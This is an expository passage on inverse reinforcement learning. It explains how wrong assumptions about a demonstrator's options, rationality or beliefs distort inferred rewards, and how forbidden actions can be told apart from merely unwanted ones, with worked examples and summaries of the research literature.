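Adding a third packet, of stale peanuts, lets us illustrate all five classes. The true rewards are 2 for plain, 1 for flashy and 0 for stale. The robot compares these with the reverse, 0 for plain, 1 for flashy and 2 for stale. It again starts by assigning 50% to each set of rewards and uses β = 1. In each row of the table, the shopper buys the best packet she considers. The last two columns show the probability the robot then assigns to the true rewards.

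| Class | Shopper considers | Robot assumes | She buys | With the true set | With the assumed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Plain, flashy, stale | Plain, flashy | Plain | 88% | 73% |
| A2 | Plain, flashy | Plain, flashy, stale | Plain | 73% | 88% |
| A3 | Plain, flashy | Plain, stale | Plain | 73% | 88% |
| B2 | Flashy, stale | Plain, flashy, stale | Flashy | 73% | 50% |
| B3 | Flashy, stale | Plain, flashy | Flashy | 73% | 27% |
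| B2, the original shopper | Flashy | Plain, flashy | Flashy | 50% | 27% |

When the shopper buys the plain packet, everything the robot infers from the purchase is true. In the A2 row, she never compared plain with stale, but she would have preferred plain, so the robot's estimate of her preferences becomes more accurate even though it assumes a comparison she didn't make.

When she buys the flashy packet, the robot wrongly assumes that she turned down the plain one. In the B2 row with three packets, it also correctly assumes that she turned down the stale one, and the two inferences cancel. In B3, the assumed set leaves out the stale packet, so the flashy packet is the worst one the robot assumes she could have bought. The robot therefore treats her purchase only as evidence for the opposite of her tastes.

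Freedman and colleagues explain that this normally doesn't happen when the assumed set contains all the demonstrator's options, because the set then includes something worse than what the demonstrator chose. The original shopper is an exception because she considered only one packet and had nothing worse to reject. Her case is a B2 error, but it misleads the robot as badly as a B3 error does.

### Paths through lava

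To measure how harmful these errors are, Freedman and colleagues built four 20-by-20 grid worlds. A robot starts in one corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal worth 2 in the opposite corner. Some squares contain lava. The robot knows the goal's value but has to infer the penalties for lava and for each step from a demonstration.

For each grid, they listed every path that is best under at least one possible reward function, and drew random pairs of choice sets from the list. This gave six pairs per class in each grid, or 24 per class. A simulated demonstrator showed the best path in its own set. The robot then inferred the reward twice, once with the demonstrator's set and once with the wrong set, and planned a path each time. *Regret* is the true reward the robot earned with the right set minus the true reward it earned with the wrong one. It can be negative, because a wrong set sometimes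 helps.

| Class | Assumed set | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Too large | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Too large, and only it has the best path | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Partly overlapping, and only it has the best path | 2.059 | 6.38 |

In one B3 case, the demonstrator had only two paths available, both of which crossed a lot of lava, and it chose the one that crossed slightly less. The robot assumed a different set of options, in which every other path was shorter and crossed less lava, so it inferred that the demonstrator wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible. When the assumed set also included the demonstrator's other path, the robot correctly learned that lava is bad but still inferred that long paths are good.

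The experiment shows that a B3 error can be disastrous, but it is weak evidence for how much worse B3 is than B2 on average. The median regret was 0 in every class, so in at least half the runs the wrong set made no difference to how well the robot did. The worst B3 run had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of that class's mean, and with 24 runs the standard error of the mean is about 1.3.

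Robots that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, and those that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. This is puzzling because the A1 and A2 rows in the peanut table show the reverse. The pattern can't hold for every pair of option sets, because a robot that assumes the demonstrator had only one option learns nothing and stays as unsure as it started.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets are also a poor model of what people overlook, and they tried a more realistic case in a fifth grid. People tend to take the word "goal" to mean the end, so the simulated demonstrator considered only paths that finish at the goal. The best path avoided the lava but didn't finish there. The demonstrator instead took a long path through some lava. The robot assumed that the demonstrator had rejected the better path, and so drew a very wrong conclusion about the reward.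 The regret was 0.666, or a third of the value of the goal. This is only one constructed example, but the error behind it is easy to imagine in practice.

### When errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the expected regret from a wrong choice set is exactly zero. The theorem needs two main assumptions:

- The demonstrator would make the same choice from either set.
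- The errors are symmetric, so that having set X while the learner assumes Y is exactly as likely as having Y while the learner assumes X.

Let V(X, c) be the true reward the learner earns if it sees choice c and infers the reward assuming the demonstrator chose from set X. If X is the demonstrator's set and Y the assumed one, the regret is V(X, c) − V(Y, c). Swapping the sets gives V(Y, c) − V(X, c), the same number with the opposite sign. Since both cases are equally likely, the average regret is zero. The A1 and A2 rows of the peanut table show such a swap, in which one robot loses as much confidence as the other gains.

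The first assumption holds when both sets contain the best option, so it covers the A classes. It does not hold for the shopper, who would have bought the plain packet if she had noticed it. The second assumption is hard to defend for real errors. People overlook options, and designers tend to list whatever is physically possible, so the assumed sets will be too large much more often than too small.

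The paper advises assuming a large choice set when in doubt, which makes the slightly helpful A2 errors more likely and the disastrous B3 errors less likely. This is a sensible way to guard against B3, but it doesn't help with the shopper or the demonstrator who stops at the goal. In both cases the assumed set was already too large, and only removing an option would have corrected the inference. The average benefit of A2 was also tiny, at 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49.

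### Missing actions and late papers

A choice set can also be wrong because of how the data was collected. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a program that learns people's values from records that exist in bulk, such as videos and website logs. A video doesn't come divided into states and actions, so another program has to identify the actions first. Suppose someone attacks a pilot in a video and the pilot hits back by reflex. If the second program labels the reflex as an action, the first will treat hitting back as something the pilot preferred to the alternatives, though the pilot may have had no choice.

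Website logs record actions more cleanly but omit everything that happens away from the computer. A log might show a student reading course notes most evenings, but not the exam or internship that the reading led to. A learner could easily infer that the student enjoys course notes, and it could make this mistake while still predicting behaviour accurately. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days.

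People also act on limited information and forget things. A learner that assumes they know everything relevant will attribute the resulting choices to their tastes, as the robot did with the peanuts.

Their most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would either write it on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day. After six days of waiting, a learner that models her as rational apart from random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the learner attributes the whole episode to random error, and its estimate of the reward returns roughly to where it started.

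Suppose doing the work has a reward of −1 for Alice, finishing the paper is worth 5, each day of delay reduces that by 0.1, and she counts everything after today at half its value. Working today is worth −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 to her, and planning to work tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−1 + 4.9) = 1.95, so she waits. She reasons the same way each day until the last, when the only alternative is not to finish, so she works. Before then she is choosing between working today and working tomorrow, not, as the learner assumes, between finishing the paper and never finishing it. Waiting comes out 0.45 better whatever finishing is worth to her, so it is no evidence about how much she values the paper.

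Steinhardt and Evans also tested a learner that allowed for this kind of impatience. It never became confident that Alice didn't care.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that, in random environments and a simulated driving task, wrongly treating demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational hurt the inference far more than their irrationality did when the learner knew its type. One simulated demonstrator planned at most four steps ahead, so it considered only the nearer of two rewards. The learner inferred from its choice that the farther reward wasn't much better. In fact, the short planning horizon had removed the farther reward from the demonstrator's options, just as the plain packaging had removed an option.

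### Which errors are harmless

No model of a person will be exactly right, so we need to know which errors a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that assumes one relationship between rewards and behaviour while the demonstrator follows another. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the learner's assumption were true. Under their stricter test, the error is tolerable only if this reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Their more lenient test requires only that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies.

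A learner that assumes a perfect demonstrator tolerates no error, even under the lenient test. If two roads are equally good and the demonstrator always takes the same one out of habit, this learner infers that the other is worse.

A learner that uses the Boltzmann model is much more robust. Under the lenient test, it tolerates any demonstrator who is most likely to take the best action in every state, whatever the exact probabilities. Under the stricter test, it tolerates only a wrong value of β. That error is harmless because behaviour depends on β multiplied by the rewards, so a learner that assumes twice the true β infers rewards half as large.

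The lenient test divides the choice set errors in much the same way as Freedman and colleagues' letters do. The error is tolerable if the shopper overlooks only the stale packet, because she is still most likely to buy the best one, but if she overlooks the plain packet she is not, and no amount of data will correct the error. The theorem requires every action to have some chance of being taken, and an overlooked option has none, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such an action as merely unlikely. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner observed the behaviour.

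Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask instead how the size of the error in the inferred reward depends on the size of the error in the model. They measure the second with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an action and the probability the model gives it. Under their assumptions,

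expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence,

where c is larger if behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The main assumption is, roughly, that an action which has become less likely as some reward rises does not become more likely again as it rises further. Simple navigation problems can violate this. Without it, they show that a tiny error in the model can lead to a huge error in the reward, though their proof uses a demonstrator whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happened to see.

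The divergence shows why the peanut error is serious. If the shopper likes value, the robot's model gives her purchase a probability of 0.27, but she buys the flashy packet every time, so the divergence is log(1/0.27), or 1.31. For the A2 shopper, who overlooks only the stale packet, it is 0.09. Hong and colleagues' result is reassuring about small errors in the model, but overlooking the best option is a large one. They report that small model errors also led to small reward errors in simulations, and with a bias derived from real people's play in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

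Inference is more sensitive to errors in the learner's assumptions about the environment. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the lenient test. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that an arbitrarily small error in either can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike.

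A wrong discount factor causes errors because potential shaping cancels out only at the right one. Suppose the walker loses 900 for stepping onto the street and gets back 1,000 one step later. These cancel at the correct factor of 0.9, but a factor of 0.91 leaves 10 in favour of the street, far more than the walker's real preference of 0.25 for the park. The example also suggests that the result is less alarming than it sounds, since it needs hidden rewards thousands of times larger than what is at stake. The 2024 paper says that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one remains among them.

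Overlooking an option can be described as a false belief about transitions. Someone who doesn't notice an unlocked door acts as if walking towards it led nowhere. If a learner uses the real map to interpret this person's route, its transition probabilities will be very different from the ones the person acted on.

A learner can also be wrong about what the demonstrator is trying to do. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan compared people who simply do a task with people who choose their behaviour to teach the learner. A learner that expects teaching and sees ordinary behaviour always does worse than one that makes the opposite mistake. This is a reason not to read too much into a demonstrator's choice.

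### Working out what the demonstrator noticed

A robot that suspects the shopper missed the plain packet can estimate both what she noticed and what she likes. Suppose it starts by thinking she is equally likely to have considered both packets or only the flashy one, whatever her tastes. After she buys the flashy packet once, its probability that she likes flashy packaging is 58%, instead of the 73% it would reach by assuming she considered both. After ten such purchases, that probability is 51%, and the probability that she compared the packets is 2%. At β = 1, someone who compared them would sometimes buy the plain one, so ten identical purchases suggest that she wasn't comparing.

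This works less well if she is reliable. At β = 5, the robot is at 66% after ten purchases, because someone who compares the packets and likes flashy ones would also buy the same packet nearly every time. The robot would then have to see her in a shop where the plain packet is hard to miss, or ask her whether she had noticed it.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, tested this kind of joint inference on simulated walkers. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant. The test used three mazes with two goals and some passages that a walker might not notice. The hardest case was a walker who preferred one goal but didn't notice the passages, and so could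 reach it in only one maze.

A standard learner counted two visits to the other goal and confidently inferred the wrong preference, while a learner that also inferred whether the walker noticed the passages identified the correct one. The decisive evidence came from the one maze where the preferred goal was easy to reach.

Rane and colleagues also showed the routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% of them identified the walker's preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the standard learner's, though each figure rests on only four cases. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might not pay attention to the passages, and the joint learner was also designed to consider this possibility. The study therefore shows that people can use this explanation once they know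 of it, but not that a learner can discover a blind spot it didn't anticipate. The walkers were also simulated.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) separates a person's beliefs from their reward by using tasks whose rewards the learner already knows. The learner first watches the person do these tasks and infers what the person believes each action does. It then uses those beliefs to infer the reward in a new task. One known task isn't enough, because the belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain any behaviour in it. Using several tasks, or assuming that people's beliefs roughly resemble reality, rules this out. In a simulated grid world, the method learned accurate rewards from demonstrators with false beliefs, where a standard method failed. The paper's study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander tested whether a program could help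 them play, not whether it could infer their rewards.

A learner may sometimes be able to infer a person's reward from their choices between clips of behaviour without knowing their beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus how promising its ending looks to them. Under this model, a learner can recover the reward even if the person is wrong about how the environment works. In the paper's experiment, the learner recovered the same reward function from two sets of choices based on different beliefs.

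Learning both the reward and a model of the person from the same data has limits. In a longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite impossibility theorems by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. These show that a learner that infers both at once and favours the simplest overall explanation always has degenerate solutions available. In the peanut example, one such solution is the hypothesis that the shopper considers only what she buys. This hypothesis fits every possible purchase and rules out no reward function. The learner therefore needs some outside information about what people tend to notice.

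Another approach is to look for gaps in the demonstrations and ask about them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, assume that people keep a feature of their behaviour steady across demonstrations if they are deliberately optimising it. If a feature varies widely, the robot says in words what it is unsure about and requests demonstrations that address it. These requests recovered rewards significantly better than random ones did. The method would probably not flag the shopper's choice, because she buys the flashy packet every time and so appears to be choosing it deliberately.

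Many methods still assume they know the demonstrator's options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares each demonstrated action with every action available in the environment, as the walker's observer did. It also treats a person's use of an off switch as a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue. A designer can get even these two options wrong, since someone who wasn't watching the robot didn't choose to let it continue.

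## Telling a forbidden action from an unwanted one

Someone walks home by the road every day and never crosses the garden beside it. The gate may be locked, the owner may forbid crossing, the walker may dislike nettles, or the walker may not have noticed the garden. The daily walk looks the same in every case, but a learner should act differently in each. If the only obstacle is a locked gate, a learner that can open it has no reason to stay out. A dislike is a reason to stay out unless the shortcut is worth enough to outweigh it, while a ban is a reason to stay out however much the shortcut is worth.

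### A ban, a limit and a price

A *hard constraint* bars the agent from an action or a state, whatever reward it would bring. A *penalty* is a negative reward that counts toward the agent's total.

A *cost limit* lies between the two. The modeller gives each action a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its expected discounted reward subject to

E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

An MDP with a limit of this kind is a *constrained MDP*. If costs are never negative and ε is 0, the agent can never incur any cost, so the limit becomes a hard constraint. If ε is above 0, the agent may sometimes take a costly action, as long as its average cost stays within the limit.

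Suppose that crossing the garden gains a learner 5 compared with taking the road, and that in a new setting it gains 8.

| Rule | Crossing gains 5 | Crossing gains 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 6 | Never crosses (5 − 6 = −1) | Always crosses (8 − 6 = 2) |
| Cost of 1 per crossing, limit of 0.1 per trip | Crosses on one trip in ten | Crosses on one trip in ten |
| Hard constraint | Never crosses | Never crosses |

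The penalty that worked in the old setting fails in the new one. The cost limit still works, but it only limits the average cost. If we assign a cost of 1 to a crash instead of a trampled flower bed, a limit of 0.1 allows a car to crash on one trip in ten.

In any single task, a cost limit has almost the same effect as some penalty, but the size of that penalty changes with the task. When crossing gains 5, a penalty of exactly 5 makes the learner indifferent, so it may cross on some trips and not on others. When crossing gains 8, the penalty has to be 8. Algorithms for constrained MDPs usually search for this number, the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, by raising the penalty while the learner exceeds the limit and lowering it while the learner is under the limit.

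### A reward of minus infinity

Removing an action has the same effect as giving it a reward of minus infinity, because the exponential of minus infinity is 0 and the action drops out of the sum in the Boltzmann formula. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) use this in one of the methods they test in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They add log ζ to the known reward, where ζ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. Since log 1 is 0 and log 0 is minus infinity, permitted actions keep their reward and forbidden ones get a reward of minus infinity.

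A finite penalty is enough to forbid an action if the agent can never gain enough to outweigh it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no course of action is worth more than 10, so a designer who knows these limits can rule an action out in every such environment with a penalty of 11, provided the agent always has a permitted alternative. But a learner that has to infer the penalty from behaviour may find only a lower bound. For example, if a walker never crosses when crossing would gain 5, the learner can conclude only that the penalty is at least 5.

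The equivalence is less useful when the agent can't fully control where it ends up. Suppose that in fog the agent has a 1% chance of straying into the garden from the road and a 20% chance from the footpath. If being in the garden has a reward of minus infinity, both routes have an expected reward of minus infinity, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. With a penalty of 100, the expected loss is 1 on the road and 20 on the footpath, so the agent takes the road.

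### Finding the ban that best explains the behaviour

IRL infers the reward from demonstrations, taking the demonstrator's options as known. Constraint inference instead starts with a known reward and infers which options the demonstrator treated as forbidden. If a demonstrator could have earned more reward by going through the garden but never did, something must have stopped them. Scobee and Sastry (2019) write in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Glen Chou and colleagues had already used this reasoning to find possible constraints, but had no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry rank them by how likely each one makes the demonstrations.

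One method of inferring constraints starts from a model that allows too much. For instance, a general model of cars might include speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². On a particular road the speed limit may be 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine may manage only 4 m/s². The method counts both limits as constraints, although one is legal and the other physical, and this is enough to predict what this car will do. But a learner with a stronger engine should keep the speed limit and drop the limit on acceleration, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

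In a world without chance, they apply the Boltzmann formula to whole paths, with β absorbed into the rewards:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

where R(path) is the path's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted paths. Forbidding something removes paths from Z, which makes every remaining path more likely. The method then works as follows.

1. It calculates how likely each path would be if nothing were forbidden.
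2. For each candidate constraint, which forbids a single state, action or feature, it adds up the probability of all the paths that the constraint would rule out. It discards any candidate that would rule out a path the demonstrator took.
3. It adds the candidate that rules out the most probability.
4. It recalculates the probabilities under the new constraint and looks for the next one.
5. It stops when the next constraint would bring the predicted paths closer to the observed ones by no more than a set threshold, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

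Suppose the known rewards are 5 for the garden, 4 for the riverbank, 3 for the road and 0 for the footpath, and the walker always takes the road.

| Forbidden so far | Predicted chance of the road | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 2.41 |
| Garden | 27% | 1.33 |
| Garden, riverbank | 95% | 0.05 |
| Garden, riverbank, footpath | 100% | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the method forbids the garden and the riverbank and then stops, because forbidding the footpath would reduce the divergence by only 0.05. The walker never took the footpath, but someone with these rewards would rarely take it even if it were allowed. Without a stopping rule, the method would forbid everything the walker didn't do, since that explains the behaviour best. Scobee and Sastry base the rule on the divergence rather than the probability of the demonstrations, because that probability depends on how many demonstrations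 there are.

Adding one constraint at a time is quick but may miss a better combination. After i steps, the method has provably ruled out at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i constraints could rule out. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and never falls below 63%.

In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even if it had been allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the method fitted the data closely by adding constraints that did not exist.

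In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same floor before the obstacle was there, which is a good reason to treat it as known. The method found the middle of the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because people avoiding the squares it had already found were unlikely to reach them.

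The missed diagonal is a limitation for any learner that moves on to a different task. Constraint inference finds a ban only if breaking it would have helped the demonstrator with their own task. If the owner has also forbidden the footpath, the learner won't discover that ban by watching this walker, and will use the footpath as soon as a new task makes it worthwhile.

The method is also sensitive to rare violations. If the walker crosses the garden once in a hundred walks, step 2 permanently discards the ban. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this and suggest allowing for constraints that people occasionally break.

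### A lion on the bridge

The step-by-step search needs a finite list of states and a known transition model. Anwar and colleagues wanted a method for robots, whose positions and joint angles vary continuously. They explain the idea with a cartoon of two bridges. A simulator rewards an agent for reaching its goal quickly, and the lower bridge is the shorter way. In the real world, a lion sits on the lower bridge, so an expert takes the upper one. An agent trained only in the simulator would take the lower bridge. An agent that sees the expert give up reward by taking the longer way can conclude that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing why.

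A neural network takes the place of a list of forbidden states. It gives each combination of state and action a number ζ between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. Its training alternates between two stages.

1. The agent learns to maximise the known reward while keeping the expected cost, 1 − ζ, below a very small limit. The limit can't be exactly 0, because the network never outputs exactly 1 and no behaviour would qualify.
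2. The network lowers ζ where the agent goes and the expert doesn't, and raises it where the expert goes. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

The researchers first tried this on two simulated robots that earn reward for covering distance. HalfCheetah has 18 numbers describing its state and 6 controlling its movement, while Ant has 113 and 8. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers forbade any position more than 3 units behind the start and gave the program demonstrations that respected this limit. The program learned to match the expert. A simpler method, which adds log ζ to the reward, did equally well.

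The researchers then applied the constraint learned from Ant to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple robot that earns reward for moving in a circle. Only agents using the constraint from the full method reached the expert's level. Agents using the constraint from the simpler method broke no rules, but they earned less than agents given no constraint, whose runs ended at the first violation. The simpler method's constraint apparently ruled out far too much. Each result averages five training runs, so the ranking could be less stable than it looks, but the gap was large.

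### Do constraints need a method of their own?

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary IRL can infer constraints. Methods like Anwar and colleagues' nest three searches, for the costs, for the multiplier λ that weighs costs against rewards, and for the agent's policy. But a cost of 1 with a weight of 6 produces the same penalty as a cost of 6 with a weight of 1. If the learner may choose costs of any size, it can absorb the weight into the cost and drop the search for λ. The problem then becomes IRL with part of the reward already known, and the learner infers only the rest. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solutions whenever every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed. A network whose output must lie between 0 and 1 doesn't meet this condition,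 so they use one with an unbounded output.

They compared their method with a version of Anwar and colleagues' method on five simulated robots, mostly with bans on certain positions. They measured how much reward a robot earned before its first violation and the share of runs in which it broke a rule. Their full method did significantly better on all four statistical summaries of the reward and on three of the four for violations. On HalfCheetah, they also tested sets of demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% broke the rule. Both methods still kept violations near zero, and the new method earned significantly more reward only at 20%.

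These results show that IRL can compete, although the two methods also used different learning algorithms for the robot's policy. Hugessen and colleagues say they can't conclude that IRL is always better. Their results also come from the same environments in which the robots learned, where a penalty that is just large enough still works.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that a constraint carries over to new environments in a way that a penalty doesn't. In their example, the shortest path to a goal earns 10 but passes through a state s^c, while the second shortest avoids s^c and earns 9. The expert always takes the second. A learner can explain this with either a ban on s^c or a penalty of 1 + η for entering it, where η is any positive number. In a new environment, the shortest path still earns 10 before any penalty,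 but the other earns only 9 − 2η. The penalty lowers the shortest path's total to 9 − η, which is still the higher of the two, so a learner using the penalty would enter s^c, while one using the ban would avoid it.

The table takes η as 0.5, so that the penalty is 1.5.

| What the learner inferred | Old setting: through s^c, around it | New setting: through s^c, around it | Choice in the new setting |
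|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.5 for s^c | 8.5, 9 | 8.5, 8 | Through s^c |
| Ban on s^c | Not allowed, 9 | Not allowed, 8 | Around it |

A penalty above 2 would have been enough to prevent rule-breaking in this new setting too. But for every finite penalty, there is some other setting where breaking the rule is worthwhile.

Hugessen and colleagues reply that the learner can infer the penalty by IRL and then reuse it as a cost with a limit, finding a new weight for each new task. In the example, a weight of 2 turns the penalty of 1.5 into 3, so the path through s^c is worth 7 and the agent goes around. If the rule is a hard constraint, the learner doesn't need to find the right weight, because it can forbid everything with a positive cost. Liu and colleagues respond that separating the cost from its weight still means solving the original constrained problem, so nobody has shown that this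 route is simpler. Their objection is fair for cost limits above 0 but weak for hard constraints.

A more serious problem for the reply is that the inferred penalties may be in the wrong places. IRL only has to make the demonstrator's path the best one, so it can put a small penalty on a harmless detour. Turning that penalty into a ban rules out the detour. Anwar and colleagues' transfer test is evidence that this happens. Their simpler method learned its constraint as an addition to the reward. When they reused it as a constraint, much as Hugessen and colleagues propose, the result was safe but nearly useless. The newer method may do better because it keeps penalties low wherever the demonstrator went, but it doesn't directly discourage high penalties elsewhere.

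Both sides also tend to overlook the demonstrator's reason for avoiding s^c. If s^c was forbidden, the learner with the penalty breaks a rule in the new setting. If the expert only disliked s^c, with a dislike equivalent to a penalty of 1.5, the expert would now go through it for a total of 8.5, and the learner with the ban loses 0.5 by going around. The old behaviour fits both reasons equally well. Treating an avoided state as forbidden is cautious and often sensible, but the demonstrations don't establish that it was forbidden.

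*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the number of samples each approach needs. The bound for constraints is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The extra samples are used to work out which untried actions would have earned more than the expert's. Since both numbers are upper bounds, the comparison suggests that constraints take more samples to learn but doesn't prove it.

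In exchange, they prove that under a hard constraint, the inferred costs keep the agent away from every action that would have beaten the expert's choice in both the old environment and the new one. They also derive conditions under which learned penalties lead to forbidden actions. The guarantee for inferred costs no longer holds when the limit is above 0, because an agent can make up for one costly action by behaving well at other times. They argue that inferred costs still transfer better than penalties in that case, since a change in the rewards doesn't affect the costs.

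Experiments in four small grid worlds compared learned penalties with learned constraints. In the original environments, the goal was worth 1 and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. In the new environments, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the agent moved at random 10% of the time. The penalties took fewer rounds to learn but led the agent into forbidden squares in the new environments. The constraints kept the agent safe, and it earned as much as the expert.

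This supports the claim that a penalty shouldn't be carried over unchanged. It is also close to the hardest possible test for a penalty, because one learned when the goal was worth 1 is bound to be small relative to a goal worth 15. The grid worlds did not test Hugessen and colleagues' proposal, which would have adjusted the weight to the new reward.

An inferred constraint can also fail to carry over. A driver who must not hit a wall also never does 100 km/h ten metres in front of it, because no brakes could stop the car in time. A learner that sees only where the driver goes may forbid both. Scobee and Sastry's method adds such cases deliberately. It removes any action that is certain to lead to a state with no permitted actions, and repeats this as the removals leave other states with none. These additions are right for the demonstrator's car, but a lorry with weaker brakes could obey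 all of them and still hit the wall. So the survey's claim that a constraint is independent of the transitions is true of the rule against hitting the wall, but not necessarily of the constraints a program infers from the driving.

### When the assumed reward is wrong

Everything so far depends on the learner knowing the expert's reward. Yue and colleagues reason that any action that would earn more than the expert's must be forbidden, since the expert would otherwise have taken it. If the learner has the wrong reward, it can mistake an unwanted action for a forbidden one, or a forbidden action for an unwanted one. Suppose the road is worth 3, the walker never crosses the garden, and the learner assumes some value for crossing it.

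| True situation | Learner assumes the garden is worth 5 | Learner assumes the garden is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Garden allowed, but worth 0 to the walker | Infers a ban that doesn't exist | Correctly infers no ban |
| Garden forbidden, but worth 5 to the walker | Correctly infers a ban | Misses the ban |

A learner that infers a ban where there is none loses reward whenever the garden would have been the best route. Missing a real ban is more dangerous and harder to notice, because the demonstrations look exactly as the learner expects. An option that the demonstrator overlooked also looks like a banned one. If the robot in the supermarket had known that the shopper likes value for money, it would have concluded that she wasn't allowed to buy the plain packet.

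A wrong estimate of the demonstrator's reliability can also change which actions the learner forbids. In the four-route example, the learner assumed a β of 1. If it assumes 0.2 instead, it expects a far more erratic walker. After forbidding the garden and the riverbank, it would still expect 35% of walks to use the footpath. The walker never uses the footpath, so the learner forbids that as well, and infers three bans from the same walks that previously led it to infer two.

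A ban can sometimes repair a bad reward. Anwar and colleagues built a small racetrack on which an agent received a reward of 3 each time it drove onto a square marked with a dollar sign. They wanted it to drive clockwise around the track, but it could get more reward by moving back and forth onto one such square. The program learned constraints from demonstrations of proper laps, and these constraints made the agent drive around the track.

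Stepping backwards was a problem only because the reward for what followed was too high. Forbidding it has the right effect on that track, but on a track with an obstacle, where a driver may have to back up, the same ban could leave the agent stuck. Anwar and colleagues' transfer tests used the constraint from Ant, so they don't show how well a ban like this would work on a different track.

### When neither the reward nor the rules are known

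Liu and colleagues write that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that researchers assume a known reward to make the problem manageable. This assumption is still standard. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the problem as recovering a constraint from the demonstrations of an expert who maximises a known reward. The survey also covers methods that infer the reward and the constraint together, including a Bayesian one and one that splits the reward into parts.

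A forbidden action is hard to tell from an unwanted one because forbidding an action is equivalent to giving it a reward of minus infinity. If the learner may choose any reward for each action, it can replace every hard constraint with a large enough penalty and predict the demonstrations just as well. Within a single task, then, constraints explain nothing that rewards couldn't already explain.

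An observer can use a demonstrator's mistakes to distinguish a mild dislike from a ban. Suppose crossing the garden gains a walker 5 units of reward, but the walker's dislike of it subtracts 6. A Boltzmann-rational walker with a β of 1 would then cross on 27% of trips, and the chance of ten trips without a crossing is about 4%. After ten such trips, a ban or a much stronger dislike is the better explanation. But if the dislike subtracted 15, the walker would cross about once in 22,000 trips, and an observer could not realistically watch long enough to distinguish this walker from one who obeys a ban.

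Several tasks are more informative than one. If the walker stays out when crossing would gain 5, 8 or 20, any penalty must be at least 20. If the walker crosses one time in ten however much it gains, a cost limit is the most likely explanation, because a large enough gain would outweigh a penalty. The 2025 paper on barrier functions describes a form of constraint inference that looks for a single constraint to explain demonstrations of several tasks, though it takes the reward in each task as known. The learner in Amin and colleagues' work serves one person through a series of tasks, so it also sees the same preferences under different rewards. But it assumes that every hidden reward lies between −1 and 1, and a ban doesn't fit within those limits.

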